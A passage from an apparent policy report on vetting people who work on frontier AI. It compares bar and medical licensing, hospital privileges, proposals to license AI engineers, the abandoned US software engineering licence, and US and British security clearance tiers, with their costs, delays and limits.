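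The study covers only people whom the bar admitted, so it cannot rule out that the inquiry kept out the worst applicants by refusing them or deterring them from applying. But Connecticut turned away only one or two people a year, and other states for which Levin found figures rejected at most about 1% of applicants. Nobody knows how many people the inquiry deterred, or how many of those would have made good lawyers.

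A Florida study gives the defenders some support. Florida can admit applicants conditionally, mostly when they have a history of addiction or mental illness, and then monitor them. Of the 44 lawyers it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, ten later faced discipline, a far higher rate than Connecticut's. The examiners may have picked out the right people, but closer monitoring also makes violations easier to catch, and some of these lawyers faced discipline merely for missing a drug test.

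Illinois had the most dramatic success when it refused to admit Matthew Hale to the bar. Hale, a white supremacist, later received a forty-year sentence for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. As Levin notes, nobody can tell whether he would have acted differently had he become a lawyer. Hale was also open about his views, so his case does not show that the inquiry can find people who hide theirs.

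Medicine offers a more promising method, which is to ask people who have supervised the candidate. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues, whose work Levin summarises, compared the student records of 235 doctors who had faced discipline with those of a control group. Supervisors' reports of unprofessional behaviour at medical school were strongly linked to later discipline, more so than poor grades. In a second study, trainee doctors with low ratings for professionalism were nearly twice as likely as others to be disciplined later. Most of the low-rated trainees were never disciplined, so the ratings would be a poor reason to end someone's career. But they came from people who had watched the trainees at work, and an AI company would probably learn more from a former manager's frank opinion than from a credit report.

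Prejudice has also shaped character inquiries. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American bar associations tightened them partly to keep out immigrants and their sons. *A Higher Bar*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes the early rules as loosely enforced and sometimes openly discriminatory. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode made the best-known case against the inquiry in a 1985 article. Courts have cited it in 28 decisions, according to Levin (2023), but the inquiry survives. Critics also say that questions about mental health discourage law students from seeking treatment. An AI company that asked its researchers the same questions could expect the same result, and would then employ people with untreated problems.

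### The people who run the boards

State legislatures pass licensing laws but leave most of the work to boards. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has counted 1,790 boards across the states. Most members are volunteers from the trade they regulate. In *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from her book on licensing, Allensworth (2025) argues that the boards put up needless barriers to harmless work and do a poor job of curbing practitioners who cause real harm.

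She blames much of this on who decides the cases. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025) points out that a judge or jury decides most legal disputes in America, but in professional discipline, members of the accused person's own profession make the final decision. Outside law, these people usually have no training in weighing evidence or running a hearing. Lawyers have the training but even more control over their own discipline. Allensworth told Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025) that lawyers have kept a more self-governing system than any other profession, whereas other professions' boards at least operate under an act of the legislature.

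Allensworth thinks licences still make sense for work that is dangerous and takes professional judgement, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. She wants licensing boards to have more money, expertise and outside members. If that fails, she wants state governments to take over the boards' decisions.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported that serious penalties against doctors had become less common between 2019 and 2021, and suggested that boards might be protecting the livelihoods of questionable doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards answered in Medical Economics' *Report on state-level physician discipline may be misleading* that a count of serious penalties leaves out much of what boards do. This objection is reasonable, because a board that orders retraining early may have fewer licences to revoke later, but it doesn't show that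 boards are removing unfit doctors. Boards also need some members from the profession, because lay people can't easily tell whether a patient was harmed by poor surgery or bad luck.

To reduce conflicts of interest without losing expertise, Britain's medical tribunals include lay members as well as doctors and sit separately from the General Medical Council's investigators. A board for AI engineers would have more trouble finding neutral experts, because most people who understand the leading models work or have worked for one of a few companies.

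### What a licence can establish

A licence shows that its holder once knew the basics. It also gives the holder duties that an employer can't cancel. Under the model rules that most American states have adopted in some form, a junior lawyer who breaks a rule on a superior's orders is still responsible, unless the question was arguable and the superior's answer was reasonable. British doctors must speak up when they think patients are at risk, even if their managers object. Someone who could lose a career by obeying has a good reason to refuse an order, and an employer who knows this may not give it. At AI companies, this could matter most when the danger comes from an executive, because the security staff who work for him can't easily stop him.

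Unlike dismissal, removal from a register also protects other employers. An engineer sacked for dishonesty may be working for a rival company a month later, but a struck-off doctor cannot lawfully treat patients at any hospital the register covers. The protection is weaker in the United States because states keep separate registers, and Levin found that some applicants who failed one state's character inquiry were admitted in another.

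None of this does much to detect hidden intent. The patient spy described earlier has a clean record and would pass both the bar exam and the character inquiry. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients over more than two decades, according to the public inquiry into his crimes. He was competent enough to keep a busy practice, and many of his patients liked him. The General Medical Council had known since 1976 that he had forged prescriptions to feed his own painkiller addiction, but it let him keep practising. Striking him off would have saved many lives, but the forged prescriptions were no sign that he would become a murderer.

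In the inequality set out earlier, *v* is the share of dangerous people whom the check keeps out. A licence probably gives a decent *v* when the danger is incompetence, but *v* may be close to zero for spies. For thieves it is somewhere in between, because a licence gives them more to lose even if it can't identify them beforehand.

### Hospital privileges

A medical licence has no levels. In most American states, any fully licensed doctor may lawfully perform brain surgery, but a second layer of permissions above the licence stops a dermatologist from trying.

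Specialist certification is part of that layer. A doctor can become certified in a field such as surgery or anaesthesia after several more years of training and further exams. Certification is voluntary in the United States, though many hospitals and insurers require it. But in Britain, a doctor must by law be on the specialist register to hold a permanent consultant post in the National Health Service.

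Hospitals set finer limits on what each doctor may do. A doctor who wants to work at a hospital applies for privileges, which are permissions to carry out particular procedures. The hospital checks the doctor's licence, training and experience, and looks for past penalties and malpractice payments in a national data bank. Senior doctors review the application, and the hospital's governing board makes the final decision. Colleagues then assess the newcomer's early cases. The hospital reviews the privileges every two or three years and can withdraw one, such as permission to operate on the spine, and leave the rest in place.

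Hospital permission is the part of the licensing system closest to vetting by access level, because the hospital grants it for a particular act and requires more evidence for more dangerous acts. An AI company could likewise require more evidence from someone who wants to switch off a model's safeguards than from someone who wants to read its code. Early midwifery laws contained a simple version of the idea. Several states prohibited licensed midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and some required them to send for a doctor when labour became abnormal.

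However, hospitals grant privileges for skill, so a surgeon with excellent results gets them whatever his loyalties. Privileges also depend on hospitals being honest with one another. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in Texas, left a hospital near Dallas in 2012 after operations that had gone disastrously wrong. The hospital let him resign and did not report him to the data bank. A second hospital, unaware of what the first knew, gave him temporary privileges, and another of his patients died. The state board suspended his licence only in June 2013, and a jury later sentenced him to life in prison.

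## Proposals to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, made the most detailed proposal to license AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), using medicine as the model. Most other calls for AI licensing concern products or companies rather than engineers. According to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, wants developers to convince a regulator that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for public licensing of frontier AI before its makers sell shares.

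Sharma starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months, some in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma blames engineers who did not know how to build better systems or whose employers told them not to. She therefore aims her licence mainly at incompetence and commercial pressure, and much less at theft or spying.

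### A Hippocratic oath for engineers

Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not, because she compares them with doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory and are not practising medicine. Training a model would count as AI engineering, but a new federal board would decide harder cases, such as whether compiling the training data or testing the model should count too.

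Applicants would need an approved education. Leading universities already teach similar AI courses, but Sharma notes that very few AI degrees require any study of safety, security or ethics. She wants all of them to require it. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, left open whether the board should also require an exam or some years of experience.

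Licence holders would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's example of a good standard is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing research, testing drafts in the field and inviting public criticism. She considers existing AI guidelines, such as those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, threadbare by comparison.

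Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board for lapses such as failing to check training data for privacy violations. The board would investigate and could impose penalties ranging from a fine or probation to loss of the licence. Victims could also sue the engineer for malpractice. Sharma accepts that medical boards are underfunded and often too lenient. She would give the AI board ample funding and equal numbers of members from inside and outside the profession, and might leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

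Sharma expects the licence to shift power from companies to engineers. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently, and an AI company likewise couldn't make a licensed engineer skip a check that the standards require. Companies would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, so a reckless order could cost them money. Engineers could also cite their professional duties when warning people at other companies about a serious risk. And since the licences would belong to the engineers, they could show them to investors and start their own companies. Sharma thinks that licensing companies instead of engineers would keep talent at the few large ones.

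The most valuable part of the proposal is the power to refuse an order, but that power depends on having a clear rule. An engineer who refuses to skip a required check has a strong case, but one who refuses to build a model because she thinks it is too dangerous may not, because Sharma's standard of care deliberately allows more than one respectable opinion. Her manager could find a licensed colleague who disagrees with her.

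### Chartered status and the "AI architect"

BCS, Britain's professional body for computing (formerly the British Computer Society), made a similar proposal before the general election of July 2024. It already awards chartered status to members who meet its standards and can expel those who break its code of conduct, but it can't stop expelled members from working. Graham Turner reported in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be ‘Struck Off’ Like Doctors?* that Alastair Revell, the president of BCS at the time, wanted the next government to make chartered status a licence to practise in key areas of computing such as AI, so that expulsion would end a career. BCS would assess applicants' ethics and competence, list them on a public register and require them to renew their registration regularly.

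The BCS plan covers leaders who use technology in areas such as health and defence, as well as the engineers who work for them. Revell pointed to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. Senior managers played a large part in the scandal, and a licence for programmers alone would not have covered them.

In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, the Dublin researchers NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) propose licensing only the members of a new profession, provisionally called the "AI architect". Other engineers could work without a licence. Architects would have to sign off certain AI systems at set points during development and use, and make sure that companies gave truthful explanations of their systems' decisions.

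To show that licensing AI developers would have precedents, NiFhaolain and colleagues counted Ireland's regulated professions. They found 229, of which 69, including surgeons and estate agents, require insurance against professional mistakes. People in all 69 can damage others' health, safety or rights, and the researchers argue that AI developers can too. Under the proposal, an AI architect's legal duties would override the employer's orders, and a company that sacked an architect for fulfilling those duties could face a claim for wrongful dismissal. Governments could begin by requiring an architect's signature on the AI systems they buy.

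None of these proposals ties the licence to how capable a model is. Sharma says the board might create tiers over time, but she is thinking of how nurses took over some of doctors' work. The BCS plan depends on how much a job matters to the public, and the architect's role depends on the kind of system. *The Manifesto on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the technology author Neal Fishman, does include a capability threshold, but only for registering AI systems, according to the press release *Technology and AI Luminary Neal Fishman Publishes Manifesto Calling for Global Licensing* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Under any of these proposals, an engineer who qualified by working on a hospital's scheduling software could use the same licence to work on the most powerful model in the world. A company that wanted stricter checks for more dangerous work would have to add them itself, as hospitals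 do with clinical privileges.

### The software engineering licence

The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. The Texas engineering board became the first in the country to do so in June 1998. Nobody in Texas may use the professional title "engineer" without a licence. The board asked two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define what an exam should test.

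The ACM's governing council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature in May 1999. In June 2000 the council withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. White and Simons (2002) explained in *ACM’s Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* that people would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought too little was known about software engineering to guarantee that.

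An ACM task force then studied whether to license people who write software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson (2002), who chaired it, reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that the task force unanimously concluded that the existing engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective. Candidates would first have to pass an eight-hour general exam with questions on chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and preparing for it would leave them less time to study computer science. Because nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company, almost nobody who wrote safety-critical software would need the licence.

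By May 2002, the Texas board listed 44 licensed software engineers. Kennedy and Vardi (2002), in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, wrote that the licence had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They had been sceptical from the start and had feared that it would do harm, but they admitted that it hadn't. None of their students had asked about it in four years. The one change they reported at Rice was renaming their software engineering course "software construction".

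Supporters, including the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), went on to develop an exam specifically for software engineers. Twelve people took the first sitting in April 2013, and six passed. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total, according to NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. After only 19 people registered for April 2018, NCEES decided to withdraw the exam following the April 2019 sitting.

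Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, said it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession. IEEE-USA, which had helped develop the exam, blamed the general exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers had no background in its subjects.

Canada has reserved the title "software engineer" in every province and territory. But NiFhaolain and colleagues note that Engineers Canada, which represents the provincial regulators, has found the practice of software engineering hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

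Hardly anyone held the Texas licence, so it can't show whether licensed engineers write safer software. It does show that few engineers will get a licence they don't need. Sharma's licence would be compulsory for company employees, which removes the main reason the American one failed. But AI companies would have a strong reason to ask Congress for the exemption that nearly every state gave to industry, and if they got it, an AI licence would probably fail for the same reason.

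### Objections and replies

Knight and Leveson's most basic objection was that nobody had agreed on what engineers of safety-critical software should know. Critics now make the same complaint about AI, which is changing faster. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a young profession can start by banning the worst practices. She says some people build models without a basic grasp of statistics, and testers already have methods for finding biases and weaknesses. Her argument supports disciplining engineers more than it supports examining them, because a tribunal can recognise gross negligence without a complete theory of good practice. When Knight and Leveson wrote, the US engineering exams had become entirely multiple choice because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Most researchers at frontier AI companies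 would probably pass a multiple-choice test of statistics, and it would show little about their judgement.

It is also unclear who on a large team should hold the licence. Knight and Leveson asked whether it would cover designers, coders, testers and managers, or even someone using a spreadsheet. Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the design he wasn't managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests that someone should likewise put a seal on each AI product and answer for everything from the training data to the final tests.

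Requiring a licensed engineer's seal makes it clear who is to blame and keeps the number of licences small. But it would do little to stop insiders from stealing the weights, because any unlicensed team member with access could still copy them, perhaps without the signing engineer finding out. If the engineer applies the seal just before release, it would also come too late to prevent damage during testing, which some models caused in 2026.

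What engineers learn for a licensing exam may be out of date within months. Knight and Leveson wrote that examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and that most states issued licences for life without requiring further training. Revell proposes regular renewal. Sharma argues that engineers would revise their standards faster than legislators could, but the psychiatric manual she admires took six years to write. A board could limit the exam to principles that last, such as testing dangerous software on a closed network, and leave each company to teach its own tools. That exam would be narrower than Sharma wants but easier to keep up to date.

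Companies might also move to countries that don't require a licence. Opponents in Texas predicted that the software licence would drive businesses out of the state. No evidence of this had emerged by 2002, though companies had little reason to leave because of a licence that their staff didn't need. The worry is more serious for AI. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote that he saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted that it was feasible. One reader replied that a licence in one country would not prevent a global catastrophe if other countries required none.

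A government purchasing rule, like the one for AI architects, is a partial answer, because a supplier would need the signature wherever its engineers worked. But the rule wouldn't affect a foreign laboratory that didn't want the contract. Sharma doesn't mind if fewer products reach the market. In an interview for a Fordham blog, she said that innovation is closer to discovery than to commerce and that research would remain free.

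Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that anyone can download an open model, change it and share it again. Fishman's manifesto would require a licence even for individuals who do this, with lighter duties for some open-source work, but no regulator could check every home computer. Sharma would leave open-source contributors alone, but suggests that the profession could forbid its members to release highly capable models openly, so that a company such as Meta couldn't order its engineers to do it. That would give the licence some influence over the models that matter most, since few volunteers can afford to train one, but it would not bring back a model that is already public.

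Her exemption for research is a bigger problem for anyone who wants scrutiny to rise with access, because it might free some researchers at frontier AI companies from needing a licence even though they have some of the most dangerous access in the industry. The board could require them to hold licences, but only by dropping her distinction between practising AI engineering and studying it.

Finally, established engineers and companies may benefit from keeping others out. Sharma admits that doctors have used their boards to limit competition. To prevent this, she relies on outside members and on antitrust law, which the Supreme Court has allowed the Federal Trade Commission to enforce against licensing boards. She adds that a licensed engineer could found a rival to her old employer. But an engineer without the right degree could not, and large companies could pay for their employees' courses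 and insurance far more easily than a start-up could.

Sharma and the ACM's task force also disagree about how malpractice suits would affect engineers. She expects courts to defer to experts, so that an engineer who followed accepted practice would be safe from liability. Knight and Leveson feared that lawyers, jurors and insurers would gradually come to define good practice, and that engineers would then choose the method easiest to defend in court over the one they thought safest. They had seen juries struggle with engineering questions in suits over faulty products. Sharma's expectation is plausible where the profession has clear standards, so her licence would be riskiest in its early years, when the profession had few of them.

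### The engineer and the faulty test

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to start testing an unreleased model's hacking ability that evening. The engineer discovers that the test network, which should be sealed, is still connected to the internet. Fixing it would take two days, but the manager wants results in the morning and tells her to go ahead.

With Sharma's licence, she could refuse and cite the rule requiring isolation, if the profession had written one. If she obeyed, she could lose her licence, and if the company insisted, it would risk a lawsuit. But her refusal might not stop the test. The manager could ask a colleague instead, and if the board had decided that testing wasn't AI engineering, the colleague wouldn't need a licence and so wouldn't risk losing one.

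An AI architect would be in a stronger position if the law required her signature before the test. The company could not lawfully start the test without it, and would be in legal trouble if it fired her for refusing to sign. But a company would employ few architects, and anyone else who noticed the fault would have to persuade one of them.

If an engineer objected to running a test on a model that was not properly isolated, a certificate would prove that she knew how to isolate one, which might help her win the argument. The body that issued the certificate might expel her if she ran the test, but she could keep working without it, and so could anyone who replaced her. She could refuse to run the test, but in most of the United States her employer could then lawfully fire her unless some other law protected her.

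Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, whether or not they hold a licence. An engineer ordered to run a badly isolated test the same evening could tell a regulator about the open connection, and could seek a remedy if the company punished her for a report the law covered. But the regulator would be unlikely to act before the test. Some of these laws also protect employees who refuse to do something illegal, though running a badly isolated test may not break any law. If a licensing law made isolation a legal duty, she would have a much stronger case for refusing the order and for reporting it.

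## How tiered government clearances work, and whether AI companies could use them

The US security clearance system is the closest existing model for vetting AI engineers by access level, because it investigates people more closely when they could do more damage in their jobs. Investigators have to guess whether someone might betray a secret years from now, willingly or under pressure, which a licensing board doesn't have to do. But the government designed the system to protect its own secrets, and an AI company can't simply enrol its staff.

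### Grading the job

The US government classifies information by how much its disclosure could harm national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave" damage.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees security clearances across the US government. Its *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require every agency to grade each job with a shared tool. An official describes the job's duties, and the tool returns a level of risk and sensitivity.

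The government also investigates people in some jobs that don't require access to secrets. It calls these jobs "public trust" positions and doesn't give the people in them a clearance. A clerk who controls benefit payments, for example, may never see a classified document but could still steal a great deal of money. An engineer who can switch off a model's safeguards is in a similar position, since she could do harm without reading anything secret.

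Agencies have long sorted their investigations into five tiers, which a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 is merging into three. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the new tiers in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

| Old tiers | New tier | Jobs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low-risk jobs, building passes and computer accounts |
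| 2 and 3 | Moderate | Moderate-risk public trust jobs; Confidential and Secret clearances |
| 4 and 5 | High | High-risk public trust jobs; Top Secret clearances and access to compartmented intelligence |

The change has barely begun. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate people under the new standards, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, made up of senior officials in charge of the reform, expects the other investigating agencies to follow by the end of September 2027. The government is reducing its vetting tiers to three, which may be a reason for AI companies not to create many fine grades of their own.

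### From the questionnaire to the decision

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the most sensitive jobs, interview the applicant and people who know them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former official at the CIA and other agencies, says these people may include neighbours, friends and family. CIA applicants also take a polygraph test.

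The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations, roughly two million a year. After an investigator compiles the file, a second official, the adjudicator, reads it and decides whether the person is eligible for a clearance.

Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since 2017, sets out thirteen guidelines for adjudicators. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Foreign influence means ties that another country could exploit, such as a parent living there. Foreign preference means acts that suggest the applicant favours another country over the United States.

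Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. Suppose an American engineer applies for a Top Secret post. She phones her brother in Taipei every week, smoked cannabis at a party three years ago and still owes $40,000 from a hospital stay. All three count against her at first. But the debt came from something she couldn't control, and she is paying it off. She used cannabis only once and has promised in writing not to do it again. Her brother teaches music and has no link to any government. She would have a good chance if she had disclosed all of this, but lying about the cannabis would probably hurt her more than having used it.

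Adjudicators have no formula for weighing these facts. SEAD-4 requires them to consider the whole person and to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so the government would rather refuse some harmless people than clear a dangerous one. An AI company that copied this rule would lose good researchers, who could go straight to a rival.

Some of the guidelines fit AI companies well. The one on outside activities, for example, would have counted against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who secretly worked on two Chinese start-ups, if anyone had found out. Other guidelines, such as the one on sexual behaviour, would be hard for a private employer to justify.

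A Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read every Top Secret document. The holder must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their job, a requirement known as "need to know." A cleared submarine engineer, for example, may not read the names of American agents in Moscow, because the job doesn't require them. The most sensitive material is divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers.

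The need-to-know rule may be the most useful part of the clearance system for AI companies, and they could adopt it without government help. OpenAI's practice of keeping most of its code in one repository conflicts with this rule. If every engineer there held a Top Secret clearance but could still browse the whole repository, one disloyal engineer could do nearly as much harm as if nobody had been cleared.

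### What happens after the decision

Investigators used to re-examine each cleared person every few years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency ended nearly all of these repeat investigations at the end of June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment and send an alert when they find a possible problem. An official then decides whether to ignore the alert, order further investigation or reconsider the person's access.

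ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026 that DCSA had enrolled about 984,000 employees of private contractors in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of all those enrolled. That implies a total of nearly four million people, some of whom hold public trust jobs rather than clearances.

Czyz told Congress in February (*Personnel Vetting*, 2026) that alerts from this monitoring that needed review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts waiting for a proper investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026.

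At a meeting covered by ClearanceJobs, contractors told DCSA that people with unresolved alerts often keep working in trusted positions. An open alert can also keep someone from moving to a new project, and employers can't find out when DCSA will resolve it. The council rated the government's progress on managing risk "poor" and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting.

Some agencies fail to act on security concerns they know about. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's report on the US immigration service. The Department of Homeland Security responded that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that these employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

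At an AI company, continuous vetting would detect an engineer's arrest or unpaid loans. It would not detect her copying files at midnight, because that would appear in the company's own access logs rather than in a government database.

### The British levels

The United Kingdom has four main levels, and each adds checks to the one below.

| Level | Who usually needs it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
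| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Civil servants, members of the armed forces and many government contractors | Identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | People who work near public figures, at certain sensitive sites or with information useful to terrorists | A security questionnaire, fuller criminal records and the files of MI5, the domestic security service |
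| Security Check (SC) | People with regular access to Secret material | Finances |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | People with regular access to Top Secret material | A long personal interview, referees and a closer look at finances |

The BPSS is an employment check, not a clearance, and employers can run it themselves. A government vetting service handles the other three levels, for which applicants need a sponsor, as in America. Officials normally expect these applicants to have lived in Britain for several years, and longer for the higher levels.

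The Counter-Terrorist Check vets people based on the places they can enter, even if they never see secret files. AI companies could likewise vet people before giving them access to rooms such as the one at OpenAI where Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder.

### Delays, costs and doubtful figures

Clearances are slow. For private contractors, an initial Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days and a Secret clearance took 197, according to ClearanceJobs' September report.

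| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |

At both levels, the decision takes longer than the investigation. A DCSA official has said that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours by making small decisions and passing them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if investigations took no time, contractors would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance unless the other stages also became faster.

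The trend across the whole government is better. Czyz reported that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114. By early 2026, the council's figure had fallen to 148 days. That average can't be compared directly with the 243 days for contractors, which includes the slowest 10% of cases.

Most new staff start work before the final decision. Agencies can make a preliminary determination after checking the form, fingerprints and the most useful records, then let the person work while the investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of workers begin this way, though only about half of agencies had supplied data when it last reported on the responses. An AI company could do the same by giving new engineers harmless work at first. Other recruits do have to wait. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective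 hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that the government's civilian cyber-defence agency was still waiting for staff it had already chosen.

DCSA's backlog fell from about 259,000 investigations in the summer of 2024 to around 100,000 in early 2026, then began to rise again. The size of the rise is unclear because the council's figures conflict. For the quarter that ended in June 2026, its main report shows about 121,000 pending cases, while its supplement shows more than 152,000. The two may count different kinds of cases, but neither explains the difference.

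Auditors have found worse problems with the data. GAO checked 305 statistics that ODNI had used to oversee clearances at seven agencies and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. It found that 86% of the figures on processing time were wrong, a third of them by at least 20%. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made clearances look faster than they were. GAO (2026) wrote in July that ODNI still had not fixed the problem.

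The computer system behind the reform is also years behind schedule. The Department of Defense began building it in 2016, after hackers broke into government systems holding vetting files on more than 22 million people, and planned to have it ready in 2019. Officials now aim for late 2027, and Czyz found that their schedule still falls short of GAO's standards. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors up to 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The completion date for the whole reform has slipped by two years, to September 2028.

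The break-in should worry AI companies too. A vetting file lists a person's debts, relatives, lovers and past mistakes, which a foreign spy would want to know before approaching an engineer. Any company that collects such files on the people who can reach its model weights creates another target, so it should ask for no more than it needs.

Delay costs far more than the investigation itself. In recent years DCSA has charged agencies a few hundred dollars for a Secret-level investigation and a little over $5,000 for a Top Secret one. An AI researcher on $600,000 a year who sat idle for 243 days would cost the company about $400,000 in salary, not counting the lost work.

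The council's quarterly reports don't include how many people are refused. Even a refusal rate would reveal little about how many spies the system stops, because agencies also refuse people over debts or drugs, and a spy might never apply. The council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work to avoid the process. AI companies would lose some candidates in the same way.

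### Why an AI company can't simply apply

Neither individuals nor companies can apply for a US clearance themselves. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a facility clearance and show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns and controls the company, including any parent companies and private equity investors. Employees can be cleared only for work that requires it.

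Some AI companies do classified work for the government and so already have cleared staff. But an engineer who trains the next commercial model at the same company usually does no classified work, however dangerous her access. Foreign investment could also complicate the use of clearances, since several frontier AI companies have taken money from state-backed funds in the Gulf.

Clearances normally go only to US citizens. Agencies can grant non-citizens limited access in rare cases, but a permanent resident who has led a research team for ten years would not ordinarily qualify. This restriction alone would prevent companies that recruit worldwide from requiring clearances on many teams.

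The deeper problem is that commercial model weights are not state secrets. Under the president's rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers doesn't qualify, although a version trained on classified data for an intelligence agency might. An engineer who stole commercial weights would face prosecution for stealing trade secrets, as Ding did, whether or not she held a clearance.

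Congress could change this with a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons designs as restricted from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen creates them. A similar law for the most capable AI models would give the government clear authority to vet the people who handle them. It would also bring private AI research under state secrecy, and customers in other countries might reasonably wonder whether they could still use the results.

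### Washington's offer of help

The government has so far offered help instead of requiring anything. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together, securing data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

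The memorandum doesn't describe that assistance. Officials might run engineers' names through intelligence databases, train the companies' own investigators or only provide a checklist. The word "may" also allows agencies to form partnerships without helping with vetting.

The work falls partly to the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The NSA knows a great deal about foreign intelligence services, but the agency that investigates millions of people is DCSA, which the memorandum doesn't mention. The defence secretary oversees both agencies and could involve DCSA.

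The deadline passed on 3 October 2026, six days before federal agents arrested Alfozan. By early December, neither the agencies nor the leading AI companies appeared to have announced a vetting partnership. Partnerships may exist anyway, since the memorandum does not require anyone to announce them.

NSPM-11 also orders officials to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on for national security problems. Horizon describes this as a vetted pool. Some company engineers who join could get clearances, but these would cover their work for the government, not for their employers.

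A provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act also calls for an "AI Security Playbook" to protect advanced AI from theft and spying, according to ClearanceJobs. The playbook's topics include protecting model weights, countering insider threats and deciding clearances, and the provision requires the intelligence director to consult AI developers. ClearanceJobs, which recruits cleared workers and would benefit from such a trend, concludes that AI security and clearance policy are converging. If companies were free to ignore the playbook, it would not make any of them vet their engineers.

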